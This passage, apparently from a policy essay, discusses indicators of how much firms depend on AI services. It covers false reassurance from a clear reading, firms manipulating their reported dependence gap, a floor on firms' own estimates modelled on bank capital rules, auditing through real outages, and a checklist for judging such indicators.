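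A green reading should give little reassurance, because it means only that this indicator shows no unusual weakness. In the example, suppose one quarter in six comes before an event. When the signal is off, the probability of an event falls from 17% to 10% with threshold Y, because Y misses half of all events, and to 7% with threshold X.

The authority can reduce the danger of false reassurance by stating next to every reading what it does not cover, such as errors in a model that keeps running or the gradual loss of human influence. The default fallback is a better safeguard because it protects people even when the reading is wrong. A false green reading would do the most damage in a country that required no safeguards until the reading changed.

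### Firms that manage the number

Once a reading has consequences, firms have a reason to improve the reading instead of their preparations. Birch could hold its drill on a quiet Friday with simple claims, or reclassify half of its claims work as non-critical. It could also keep its reported gap just below the level at which the authority starts asking questions.

Banks do something similar with their own risk models. Mehta cites the Basel response, under which a bank's own estimate may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. The same approach could work for AI. Suppose Birch claims that it could cover 60% of its AI-supported work, which implies a dependence gap of 32 points, but it covers only 12.5% in a standard drill, which implies a gap of 70. The authority would then count a gap of at least 51 points (72.5% × 70). The firm could still argue that the standard drill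 is too crude, but its own estimate could reduce the counted gap by at most 27.5%.

Mehta also wants outside auditors to check the figures, with penalties for misreporting. Dependence can also be checked in a way that risky assets can't, because AI services often fail for an hour or two. If Birch's gap is 32 points, a two-hour outage would leave it 80 claims behind. If its records show a backlog of 175 claims instead, its gap was 70 points.

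These checks cost money, and a determined firm will still find ways around some of them. But some attempts to improve the number are welcome. If Birch restores its old software only to avoid a red reading, its customers are still just as well protected.

### A checklist for judging an indicator

The questions below apply to any proposed indicator of AI dependence. Those about the event, the archive, the threshold and the scoring date have to be answered before an event happens, because nobody can answer them honestly afterward.

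| Question | A good answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which event does it warn of? | A written rule for duration, reach and severity, applied by someone other than the indicator's designer | "Serious disruption", left for later interpretation |
| Does it measure dependence? | It gives Alder and Birch different scores | It counts users, spending or share prices |
| Are the original data available? | An archive holds every reading as first published, with its data and survey questions | Only the latest revised series exists |
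| Who chose the threshold, and when? | The authority published it before the test, with the weight on missed events that it implies | The designer chose it after looking at an outage |
| When will someone score it? | A fixed date, a method and a result that would count as failure | "When enough data are available" |
| What happens at each level? | Named actions, and an official who must explain any decision not to take them | A promise to keep monitoring |
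| Who checks the firms' answers? | Auditors, through unannounced drills and backlogs from real outages | The firms themselves |
| What has it got wrong? | A public list of missed events, false alarms and changes to the formula | A list of successes |
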